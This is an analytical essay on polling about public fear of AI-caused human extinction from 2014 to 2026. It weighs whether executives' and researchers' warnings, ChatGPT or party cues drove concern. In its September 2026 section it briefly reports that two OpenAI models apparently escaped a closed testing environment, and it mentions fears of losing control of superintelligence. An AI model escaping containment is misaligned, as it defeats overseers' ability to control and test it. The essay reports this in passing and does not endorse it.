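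Some coverage of the HarrisX poll presented it as a change in public mood. Hot Air's *Poll* (2019) had a headline saying that a majority "now recognize" the threat, and KREM, a local television station, reported that Americans were becoming more afraid. The share who saw a threat had risen three points since the previous November, according to *57% of voters believe that Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) is threat* (2019). A change that small could easily be chance in polls of about 1,000 people. Only 16% of voters called the threat very serious.

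The most careful of the early surveys was by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), two researchers linked to Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2018 they asked 2,000 Americans to suppose that people could one day develop machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, and to rate how good or bad the overall long-run effect on humanity would be. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 34% expected a harmful effect, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 18% did not know.

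The 12% is hard to compare with the other figures. People had to choose the one outcome they expected, so someone who was very worried about a one-in-five chance of extinction would probably have chosen a milder answer. But some of the 12% may have been thinking of disasters short of extinction.

| Poll | Date | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | December 2014 | Americans | Whether they agreed with Hawking that AI could end humanity | 27% probably would, 50% probably would not |
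| Monmouth | 30 March to 2 April 2015 | 1,005 US adults, by telephone | How worried they were that AI could threaten the human race's existence | 44% very or somewhat worried, 55% not |
| YouGov for the British Science Association | March 2016 | British public | Whether AI threatens humanity's long-term survival | 36% yes |
| Morning Consult | 2017 | 2,200 Americans, online | Whether AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | 50% agreed, 31% disagreed |
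| Brookings | 9 to 11 May 2018 | 1,535 US internet users | Whether AI is a threat to human beings | 32% yes, 24% no, 44% no opinion |
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2018 | 2,000 Americans, online | The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity | 34% harmful, including 12% extremely bad, possibly extinction |
| HarrisX for ScottRasmussen.com | 17 to 18 April 2019 | 1,004 US registered voters | Whether AI is a threat to the human race | 57% at least somewhat, 43% no |

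The percentages in the table cannot show whether concern rose or fell between 2014 and 2019, because no two of the polls used the same question.

### How the same public can give 44% and 5%

In September 2016, 5% of Britons chose robots or AI when YouGov asked them to name up to three causes most likely to make humans extinct (*There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial*). Nuclear war came first with 38%, followed by climate change with 31%, a pandemic with 27% and a meteor strike with 26% (*Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most*).

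People who doubt that the public has long feared AI can cite YouGov's 5%, and those who disagree can cite Monmouth's 44%. The first poll was British and the second American, but nationality cannot be the main reason for the gap. Six months before the 5% result, YouGov surveyed people in Britain for the British Science Association, and 36% said that AI threatened humanity's survival.

The two questions measure different things. People can be somewhat worried about AI and still think nuclear war is much more likely to kill everyone. They would count as worried in Monmouth's poll but would not be in YouGov's 5%. Most of Monmouth's 44% were only "somewhat" worried.

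The list also made AI compete with more familiar dangers, and people could choose only three. In YouGov's 2022 version of the question, the people who named any cause chose about 2.4 on average, based on the percentages in its *Survey Results* (2022). Many of them could have added AI without dropping another cause, so the limit explains less than it might appear to. They seem to have thought that AI was not a leading candidate, or not to have thought about it at all.

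Choosing a cause also doesn't show that someone is worried. In 2022, 43% of Britons chose nuclear war, but 79% thought an extinction event in their lifetime was unlikely. The question measures what people think the cause would be if humanity did die out. News can change their answers quickly. YouGov found that after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the share of Britons who chose nuclear war rose from 43% to 61%, while the shares for other causes barely changed.

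The clearest evidence comes from a 2016 survey that asked the same people both kinds of question. In it, 5% of Britons chose robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction, but 27% said the government should be making realistic contingency plans for that threat. So more than a quarter took the danger seriously enough to want a plan, although very few would have put it in their top three.

Polls that ask for a probability can make the public look calm or alarmed, depending on which figure is quoted. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reported that when it asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% but the median was about 15%.

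The 44% and 5% figures are therefore both accurate, because they come from different questions. In the mid-2010s, a large minority of people expressed some worry about AI extinction when pollsters raised it, but very few considered it one of the main ways the world might end.

### AI among other dangers

Zhang and Dafoe also asked each respondent to rate five of 15 potential global risks, most of them adapted from a World Economic Forum report, on how likely they were within ten years and how severe they would be. They defined a global risk as something that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Americans considered natural disasters, cyber attacks and extreme weather the most likely, and weapons of mass destruction the most damaging. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that the harmful consequences of AI were near the bottom for both likelihood and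 severity, alongside those of synthetic biology.

AI ranked low only because people gave surprisingly high numbers to every risk. The average estimate for harm from AI must have been about 43%. The median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 54%, and the researchers calculated that if people thought AI would become a global risk only once such machines existed, their answers implied an 80% chance of global harm in that case. Taken literally, the answers meant that about eight of the 15 risks would happen within ten years. The researchers suspected that people were drawn to the middle option, 40% to 60%, and warned against taking the figures literally.

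They suggested two explanations for AI's low position. Americans may not have thought of AI as a substantial global risk, or they may have expected the danger to be more than ten years away. The 34% who expected high-level machine intelligence to be harmful in the long run make the second explanation more plausible. But half the sample expected this technology within about a decade, so the second explanation would also require them to have believed that the harm would take years to appear. It seems at least as likely that most people had never tried to make the two answers consistent.

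### Support for planning rose before ChatGPT

YouGov repeated its British survey questions on 21 to 23 January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share of people who chose AI as a likely cause of extinction hardly changed. The share who wanted the government to plan for it rose from 27% to 43%, the biggest change for any threat in the survey, according to YouGov.

| Threat | Likely cause of extinction, 2016 | Likely cause, 2022 | Government should plan for it, 2016 | Should plan, 2022 |
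|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 76% | 79% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 75% | 81% |
| Pandemic | 27% | 30% | 73% | 84% |
| Robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 27% | 43% |

The 2016 planning figures for the first three threats are calculated from the increases YouGov published, so each could be off by a percentage point.

Covid-19 probably made people more supportive of planning in general, including for AI. Support for planning rose by 11 points for pandemics, 16 for AI and only three for nuclear war, so general caution is unlikely to explain all of the increase for AI. However, about three-quarters of the public already supported planning for nuclear war and climate change, which left less room for growth.

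Some people will support government planning for almost any threat. In 2022, 15% of Britons wanted the government to plan for an alien invasion and 20% for a religious apocalypse. Many more wanted it to plan for AI, though 33% were opposed and 24% did not know. Plans in case bees died out had 72% support.

The increase shows that concern about AI, at least of this mild and practical kind, was already growing before the public had used a chatbot that could write essays and before company heads signed the CAIS statement. Two measurements more than five years apart cannot show when it grew or why. Hawking and Musk repeated their warnings during those years, but people also began using voice assistants and read about self-driving cars and facial recognition.

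### Were the early polls free of elite influence?

Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all publicly warned about AI by January 2015, two months before Monmouth University began its poll. Critics who think elites created the fear can reasonably argue that the poll measured the effect of this first wave of warnings, and that the second wave in 2023 built on it.

The warnings also influenced which questions pollsters asked. YouGov's December 2014 question was about Hawking's prediction. Morning Consult's phrase "greatest existential threat" closely resembles Musk's description of AI in the 2014 speech where he compared developing it to summoning a demon. Pollsters write questions about things in the news, so few polls measured the fear before anyone famous voiced it.

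Monmouth's data provide a partial test. If the warnings had created the worry, people who followed AI news should have been more worried than people who did not. Monmouth asked respondents how much they had read or heard about recent developments in AI, and found no substantial difference:

- Of those who had heard a lot, 44% were worried.
- Of those who had heard a little, 42% were worried.
- Of those who had heard nothing at all, 47% were worried.

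More than a third of Monmouth's sample had heard nothing about recent developments in AI, and 30% had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", which makes it harder to attribute the 44% directly to Hawking and Musk. Interviewers had to explain that the term meant computers thinking for themselves. People who knew nothing about AI still said how worried they were, which suggests that many made up their minds during the call.

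Education makes the comparison harder to interpret. Only 28% of college graduates were worried, compared with 54% of people with a high school education or less, and graduates were also much more likely to have heard a lot about AI. Based on education alone, we would expect people who had heard a lot to be less worried than everyone else, but they weren't. Perhaps the warnings did raise worry among people who heard them, but their higher education hid the effect. Only about 120 people had heard a lot, so the figure for that group could be off by about nine points either way. "Recent developments" might also have meant Siri or self-driving cars to people who had never seen Hawking's warning.

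Two other findings suggest that the first wave of warnings had a limited effect. In December 2014, the same month Hawking made his prediction, half of the Americans YouGov polled rejected it despite his fame. Less than two years later, only 5% of Britons chose AI from YouGov's list. Answers to the list question do respond to events, as the rapid rise in nuclear fear after the invasion of Ukraine shows, so any effect the warnings had on the salience of AI extinction in Britain was either small or had faded by September 2016.

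None of this excludes indirect influence, and a poll from 2015 cannot separate the effect of second-hand warnings from that of *The Terminator*.

### What the early polls rule out

These polls show that company leaders did not invent the fear in 2023. For more than eight years before then, substantial minorities of Americans and Britons, and half or more in some polls, had told pollsters that AI might threaten humanity. Executives could still have helped spread the fear in 2014 and 2015, when Musk and Altman were preparing to start OpenAI.

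The early polls also fit poorly with the idea that worry passed from AI researchers to the public. In 2016, researchers gave an average probability of 27% that high-level machine intelligence would be extremely good for humanity, and 9% that it would be extremely bad. When Zhang and Dafoe put both groups' answers on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), the American public was more pessimistic, averaging −0.17 to the researchers' 0.08. A few famous people who were not AI researchers, such as Hawking, Musk and Gates, could still have persuaded the public of something that most researchers did not believe.

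Party leaders do not seem to have been responsible for this worry either. Zhang and Dafoe found no statistically significant difference between Republicans and Democrats in support for developing high-level machine intelligence. In Britain in 2022, Conservative voters were slightly more likely than Labour voters to choose AI as a cause of extinction (10% to 6%) but slightly less likely to want a plan for it (39% to 43%). We would expect roughly this pattern on an issue where the parties have not taken sides. These results don't show whether party cues began to matter later.

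The polls cannot establish where the original worry came from, or how much of it existed before 2014. They also show that the worry was shallow. People expressed it when asked, but few put AI among the main threats to humanity, and a large share had no opinion when the pollster allowed that answer. The warnings of 2023 could therefore have made the fear stronger and more salient. But when Monmouth repeated its question in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release and two months before the FLI letter, the share who were worried had already risen from 44% to 55%.

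## Did the warnings of 2023 raise public concern?

The warnings of 2023 probably raised public concern for a while, but by less than their timing suggests. Americans and Britons were both more concerned about AI in the summer of 2023 than they had been in 2022. But worry about extinction had risen before the FLI letter, and ChatGPT came out a few months before the warnings. In the United States, concern about extinction then fell for well over a year, even though people in the industry kept warning about it.

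### The rise that came before the warnings

Monmouth University telephoned 805 American adults between 26 and 30 January 2023 for the poll in which worry about extinction reached 55%. Most of the 11-point increase since 2015 was in the share who were very worried, which rose from 16% to 25%. The share who were somewhat worried rose from 28% to 30%. The margin of error was 5.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase. That spring's warnings had not yet appeared, so they cannot have caused the increase.

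Americans had also heard much more about AI by then. The share who had heard a lot about recent developments rose from 12% to 35%, and 60% had heard of ChatGPT or similar products. This publicity does not clearly explain the rise in worry, because people who had heard a lot were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, just as in 2015. So worry must have risen by a similar amount in all of these groups.

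The results by age also fit badly with the idea that publicity caused the worry. Among adults under 35, the share who had heard a lot rose by 33 points, more than in any other age group, but the share who were worried rose by only four points, compared with 12 among people aged 55 and over. Each group had only two or three hundred people, so these figures are rough.

General pessimism about AI had hardly changed. Between 2015 and 2023, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share who expected it to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. Perhaps opinion about jobs had little room to get worse. Still, Americans had become more afraid for humanity's survival without expecting more harm overall. One would expect extinction warnings to produce this pattern, but it appeared before the warnings of 2023.

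Eight years passed between the two polls, so they don't show exactly when the increase happened. Some of it may have come before ChatGPT, as the increase in British support for government planning did. Some may also be due to changes in the questionnaire. In 2023 Monmouth added questions about ChatGPT, AI-written news and cheating at school, and put them before the one about extinction. The question immediately before the extinction one was also new, and was about whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs. People who have just thought about whether AI needs a regulator may be more likely to say that it is dangerous.

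Monmouth's definition of AI is less of a problem. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, suggested that the poll's negative results might partly reflect a "relatively scary" definition, which mentioned computers that can think for themselves. But Monmouth used much the same definition in 2015, so it could have made both results more negative without causing the difference between them.

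Monmouth's result adds to the evidence from earlier polls that the warnings of 2023 did not create the fear. It is consistent with older warnings, such as Musk's, having amplified the fear, and also with elites having had nothing to do with it.

### Polls from the spring of 2023

YouGov first asked Americans its question about extinction on 3 April 2023, soon after the FLI letter appeared. In *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race and 27% were somewhat concerned, a total of 46%.

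Some people objected on social media that the earlier questions had primed respondents by putting the danger into their minds. One had asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people. Another had told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause and had quoted the letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity". In response, YouGov ran a revised poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the pause question after the extinction question, and asked about eight other possible causes of extinction as well as AI. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and 10% did.

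The result was again 46%, so reading about the letter's fears immediately before answering apparently made no difference. However, the revised poll may have primed people in another way, because it began by asking how likely humanity was to end within the next ten, 100, 1,000 or one million years. The two influences could have cancelled out.

The revised poll also showed how readily people say they are concerned about extinction when a pollster names a cause:

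- 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about a world war.
- 53% were concerned about a pandemic and 52% about climate change.
- 46% were concerned about AI.
- 42% were concerned about an act of God and 37% about an asteroid.
- 31% were concerned about a global inability to have children, and 25% about an alien invasion.

43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race in general, fewer than were concerned about AI causing it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned about the human race ending. YouGov concluded that mentioning a specific cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned.

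YouGov's 46% is not directly comparable with Monmouth's 55% in January, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern fell. Monmouth asked whether AI could eventually pose a threat, while YouGov asked whether it would cause the end of the human race. YouGov also let people say they were not sure, and 13% did. Among those who gave an opinion, about 53% were concerned. That is close to Monmouth's figure, perhaps by coincidence, but the polls show no sign of a surge in worry after the FLI letter.

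Two polls in May produced higher numbers. Inquirer's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults online from 9 to 15 May, about a week after Hinton's departure became news. It found that 61% agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Quinnipiac University polled 1,819 adults from 18 to 22 May and asked whether they thought AI would threaten humanity or help it. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reports that 54% chose the threat and 31% chose the help.

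Both polls ended before the CAIS statement, so a majority of Americans were willing to call AI a threat to humanity before Altman and other company heads jointly said it might be. But there are no earlier results for either question, so the polls cannot show whether opinion had changed. The agree-or-disagree format probably raised the Reuters/Ipsos figure.

### Before and after the CAIS statement

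The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from Rethink Priorities. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports its survey of Americans on 14 April 2023, with results adjusted to match the adult population. Elsey and Moss thought YouGov's question about AI ending the human race was ambiguous, because people who say they are "somewhat concerned" might mean that it is fairly likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. They instead asked how much people worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. They estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all.

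Rethink Priorities (2023) asked the same question again on 2 and 3 June. In the seven weeks between the surveys, Hinton had left Google, Altman had testified to Congress and the CAIS statement had appeared. The share who worried only a little or not at all was now 68%. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%.

To measure the overall change, the researchers estimated how often a randomly chosen American from the June survey would be more worried than one from the other survey, with ties split evenly. Their estimate was 52%, compared with the 50% expected if nothing had changed. They considered the two sets of answers "essentially equal" and could not rule out that there had been no change.

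This counts against the view that the warnings drove the fear. If people answer surveys based on whatever is most salient, as Zaller argued, a survey taken three or four days after the CAIS statement should have measured its effect near the peak. But the question was about the negative effects of AI in general, and someone can believe that extinction is possible without worrying about it often. The April survey also came after the FLI letter, so the letter may already have raised concern by then.

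British polls, by contrast, seem to show that concern rose. YouGov (2023) repeated its list question shortly after the CAIS statement, which had made newspaper headlines and drawn a response from the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. It found that 17% of Britons chose robots or AI as one of the likeliest causes of human extinction, up from 7% in early 2022. YouGov reported that no other cause had gained over the previous 15 months. It seems to have been comparing the result with its poll taken just after Russia invaded Ukraine, because nuclear war, at 55%, was still well above its level of January 2022. The share choosing AI more than doubled whichever of the two 2022 polls is used for comparison.

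Support for government planning rose by 20 points to 64%. Britons gave about as much support to planning for meteorites (62%) and for volcanoes and tsunamis (64%), but far more to planning for nuclear war (88%) and pandemics (87%).

About one in ten Britons expected an extinction event in their lifetime, no more than the year before. They had changed their minds only about what might cause one. AI moved up their list of dangers while their sense of the overall danger stayed the same, which is close to what agenda-setting research predicts.

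The British rise fits amplification well, because 27% already wanted a plan for AI in 2016, and the fastest growth was in how often people named AI as a threat. It fits sincere transmission from experts about equally well, since the poll cannot show why the signatories spoke. The idea that messaging manufactured the fear fits the list question, where very few people named AI at first, but not the planning question, where more than two-fifths already wanted a plan in 2022.

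The British and American results can both be right. Rethink Priorities compared two dates seven weeks apart, both after ChatGPT's release and the FLI letter. YouGov's British polls were more than a year apart, and ChatGPT's release and all of that spring's warnings came between them. Most of the British increase could have happened before April 2023. The warnings may also have changed which dangers the public named without making many people anxious.

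Pew Research Center (2026) has the best record of general concern about AI, though its question does not mention extinction. It asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in early August 2023. Most of the change came from people who had previously felt equally concerned and excited.

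| Date | Event or poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 12–18 December 2022 | Pew Research Center, US | 38% more concerned than excited |
| 26–30 January 2023 | Monmouth University, US | 55% worried about a threat to human existence (44% in 2015) |
| March 2023 | FLI letter | |
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov, US | 46% concerned that AI will end the human race |
| 14 April 2023 | Elsey and Moss, US | 28% worry a fair amount or more about AI's negative effects |
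| Early May 2023 | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public | |
| 9–15 May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, US | 61% see a threat to humanity's future |
| 18–22 May 2023 | Quinnipiac, US | 54% think AI will threaten humanity |
| 30 May 2023 | CAIS statement | |
| 2–3 June 2023 | Rethink Priorities, US | 32% worry a fair amount or more about AI's negative effects |
| Early June 2023 | YouGov, Britain | 17% choose AI as a likely cause of extinction (7% in early 2022) |
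| 31 July–6 August 2023 | Pew Research Center, US | 52% more concerned than excited |

### Concern fell while the warnings continued

YouGov kept asking Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell by ten points in 20 months, then partly recovered.

| Date | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
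| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The samples differed slightly, because the 2023 polls covered all adults and the later ones only adult citizens. The later polls had margins of error of about four points, so a difference of two or three points between neighbouring rows means little, but the fall from 46% to 36% is too large to be chance.

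Warnings continued during those 20 months. Leike's widely read resignation post appeared in May 2024. The reading two months earlier was 39%, and the next one, in December, was 36%, so any alarm the post caused among the wider public had faded by then. Executives, however, were talking less about extinction. Altman's statements had softened by November 2023, so a critic could argue that concern faded because the company heads had stopped encouraging it.

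The manufactured version predicts this fall in concern after a campaign ends, but more than a third of Americans were still concerned at the lowest reading, far more than we should expect if a campaign had created the fear from nothing. Amplification predicts a rise above the baseline followed by a return towards it. That may well be what happened, but nobody can check it with these polls. YouGov first asked the question after the FLI letter, so the baseline could have been 36% or 46%.

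Familiarity could also have calmed people, as chatbots that had seemed uncanny in early 2023 became tools for ordinary tasks such as writing emails. YouGov found that the share of Americans who ever used AI tools rose from 51% in March 2024 to 59% in December.

The jump in general concern about AI lasted, while concern about extinction rose and fell. Pew Research Center found 51% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, almost the same as in 2023. People's greater wariness of AI in their daily lives does not seem to have depended on fear of extinction.

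Concern about extinction increased again in the first half of 2025, from 37% in March to 43% in June, according to YouGov (2025). The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Between March and June, the share who were very concerned rose by five points each for deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and the decline of face-to-face contact, but by only two points for extinction, from 14% to 16%. A general dislike of AI that raised every kind of concern explains this pattern better than a new round of extinction warnings, which should have raised concern about extinction more than the other worries.

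YouGov also put its list question to Americans in August 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that 16% chose robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). The 17% found in 2023 was a British figure, so comparing the two does not show whether opinion changed.

The American figures help test the party-cue version. On the list question, Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to choose AI, by 18% to 12%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of Trump voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters. Party leaders might have caused these gaps, but the first has a simpler explanation. Respondents could choose up to three causes, and 56% of Democrats used one choice on climate change, but only 12% of Republicans did. Elsey and Moss noticed the same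 pattern in April 2023, when people could choose only one cause and an estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. They thought that some Republicans who rejected climate change chose AI instead. None of this suggests that party leaders taught their supporters to fear AI, and worry was common among supporters of both parties.

### ChatGPT as a rival explanation

ChatGPT explains the 2023 increases in concern at least as well as the warnings do. Monmouth, YouGov in Britain and Pew all found a rise, and each had taken its earlier poll before ChatGPT's release or within three weeks of it, when few people had tried ChatGPT. Rethink Priorities conducted both of its surveys after the release and found almost no change. YouGov mentioned both ChatGPT and the warnings when it explained the British result.

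Using AI tools may have convinced some people that AI could become dangerous, without any warning from scientists. In the revised YouGov poll of April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, and younger people use AI more. Age may therefore explain most of the difference between users and non-users. Frequent users had probably also read more news about AI, including the warnings.

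ChatGPT may also have caused the warnings. The FLI letter was a reaction to models like OpenAI's, and would have made little sense a few years earlier. If the new systems alarmed both the public and the experts, public worry and expert warnings would rise together even if the letter changed no one's mind. Alternatively, ChatGPT might have had little effect on most people until it led famous scientists to speak out and editors to print what they said, in which case the warnings caused much of the rise in concern. Polls a year apart would look the same in both cases.

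Critics could reply that ChatGPT's release, and the excited publicity around it, was itself industry messaging. That is reasonable if "messaging" means everything a company does to attract attention. But the claim that public fear comes from messaging then becomes much weaker, because it would count people who tried a product and drew their own conclusions as having been swayed by a campaign.

### What a cleaner test would need

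Hardly any pollsters asked the same question every week or two from before November 2022, so it is hard to tell whether concern jumped when ChatGPT appeared, when the FLI letter appeared or at some other time. Comparable opinion data on AI over long periods are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, and most surveys record a single moment. Some pollsters who asked again soon afterwards changed the question. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked how likely AI was to cause extinction and offered answers in words, such as "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage, so the two sets of answers cannot show whether opinion moved.

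Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be better still. A researcher could ask them whether they had used a chatbot and whether they had seen a warning, and compare how their concern about AI changed. Changes among people who had used ChatGPT but missed the CAIS statement would show the effect of the product, while changes among people who had read about the statement but never used a chatbot would show something closer to the effect of the warning. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who read about AI extinction may have been more anxious to begin with, but it would show whose opinions had changed.

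A survey already under way when a warning appeared could help too. If a pollster had interviewed people from 28 May to 1 June 2023, those who answered before the CAIS statement could be compared with those who answered after it. ChatGPT was already six months old, so its arrival could not explain a sudden difference between 29 and 31 May. The pollster would also need to ask about a danger the statement did not mention, such as cheating at school, to check that people had not become gloomier about AI in general.

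These methods work best for a single, sudden warning that reaches a very large audience and does not come soon after a major new product. Most of the warnings of spring 2023 do not meet these conditions.

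## What happened to public opinion when AI researchers' warnings spread in September 2026?

Fear of AI extinction probably rose in the United States in September 2026, but the polls cannot show exactly how much, or how much of the rise the warnings caused. Pollsters mostly asked new questions that month, so nobody knows how people would have answered them in August. Since 2023, liberals have become much more worried about extinction than conservatives. That could mean people are adopting politicians' views, although most of the other evidence suggests that party loyalty has had only a modest effect so far.

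### The resignation and the reaction

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The accusation drew much more attention when Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, backed it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

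Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma had said much the same when they resigned, but to far fewer people. Hubinger's estimate was not new either. Geoffrey Hinton had put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk as high as 20%. According to Axios, researchers and the public understood such numbers differently. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, but almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

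Many people thought Hubinger's post was either a terrible mistake by Anthropic or fear marketing, since the company was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The public was less suspicious in a poll for Politico a few days later. About half of Americans said that AI leaders who warned of extinction genuinely believed it, and 26% said the warnings were marketing.

Polls from mid-September measured the public's response to other news as well as Coxon's post. By 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Musk and Sam Altman had endorsed the idea. People were also hearing about AI systems misbehaving. The 1,100 employees who wrote to the government in July did so after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment.

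### What pollsters asked

The first poll came within a week. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). CBS News published its own poll on 18 September (*Will AI harm humans?*), and YouGov, polling for The Economist, asked how serious AI's risks are (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the highest figure for extinction at the end of the month. In October the Associated Press published a poll conducted with the research centre NORC (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

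The best poll from before the resignation is YouGov (2026), which in the spring repeated the extinction question it had asked since 2023.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | How concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race | 18% very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
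| CBS News | Published 18 September | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worried |
| YouGov for The Economist | 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | How concerned people are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
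| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Only YouGov, Politico and Quinnipiac measured concern about human extinction from AI, by asking about the human race or its survival. People who worry that AI will harm people, or that it is developing too fast, may be thinking of car crashes or lost jobs.

### Did concern about extinction rise?

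Concern was already recovering before September, rising from a low of 36% in late 2024 to 45% in spring 2026, almost the same as in April 2023. Sharma's warning in February had no visible effect. YouGov's reading about two months later was only two points higher than the previous summer's, with a margin of error of nearly four points.

Comparing this 45% with Politico's 63% or Quinnipiac's 73% does not show that fear soared, because the questions were very different. YouGov asked whether AI *will* end the human race, and 18% of people said they were not sure. Politico asked whether it *could*, and many of the 63% chose a moderate risk.

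Wording may not explain the whole difference, though. In early 2023, Monmouth asked a question close to Quinnipiac's and got 55%, about the same as YouGov's figure among people with an opinion. YouGov's figure for that group was still only 54% in spring 2026, but Quinnipiac got 73% in September. If the two wordings still gave similar results, most of the 19-point difference would be new concern.

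This is weak evidence, because it compares results from three pollsters, and Quinnipiac's use of the word "potentially" may have made it easier for respondents to express concern. Polls on the speed of AI development show how misleading such comparisons can be. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and in October AP-NORC found 64%. Taken at face value, this drop would mean that the most widely read extinction warning to date made people less worried about the pace of AI.

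Quinnipiac offers a better comparison because it asked the same question in March and September: whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm and 34% expected more good, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. So the warnings do not seem to have made people more pessimistic about AI in everyday life. If concern about extinction did rise, it rose without a similar rise in that pessimism, as it had in Monmouth's polls between 2015 and 2023.

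YouGov did report that other kinds of worry were growing. It described concerns as "rising quickly" in its article on the poll of 18 to 21 September. In Britain, it published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings. These findings are consistent with the news having increased worry, but they are about AI in general, and people can consider its risks more serious without expecting it to kill everyone.

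The September answers also differed in emphasis from the researchers' warnings. Coxon and Hubinger were mainly afraid that people would lose control of superintelligent systems. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Most people (74%) also said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If insiders' warnings made Americans more afraid, this happened despite that distrust, which is easier to understand if the warning came from an employee who had just resigned than if it came from a chief executive.

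### The gap between liberals and conservatives

The biggest political change is in answers to YouGov's extinction question. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Cue-taking predicts a gap like this, but only after politicians take sides, when supporters adopt a politician's view and some opponents adopt the reverse.

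YouGov's headline figures are dated only by year, so the 2026 survey could have been done before or after Coxon's resignation. Other polls give a rough idea of when the gap opened. Each row below lists the more left-leaning group first.

| Date | What people said | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 (Reuters/Ipsos) | AI could threaten humanity's future | 60% of Biden voters | 70% of Trump voters |
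| 2023 (YouGov) | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| October 2025 (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% of Democrats | 47% of Republicans |
| February–March 2026 (YouGov) | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 (YouGov) | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% of Democrats | 48% of Republicans |
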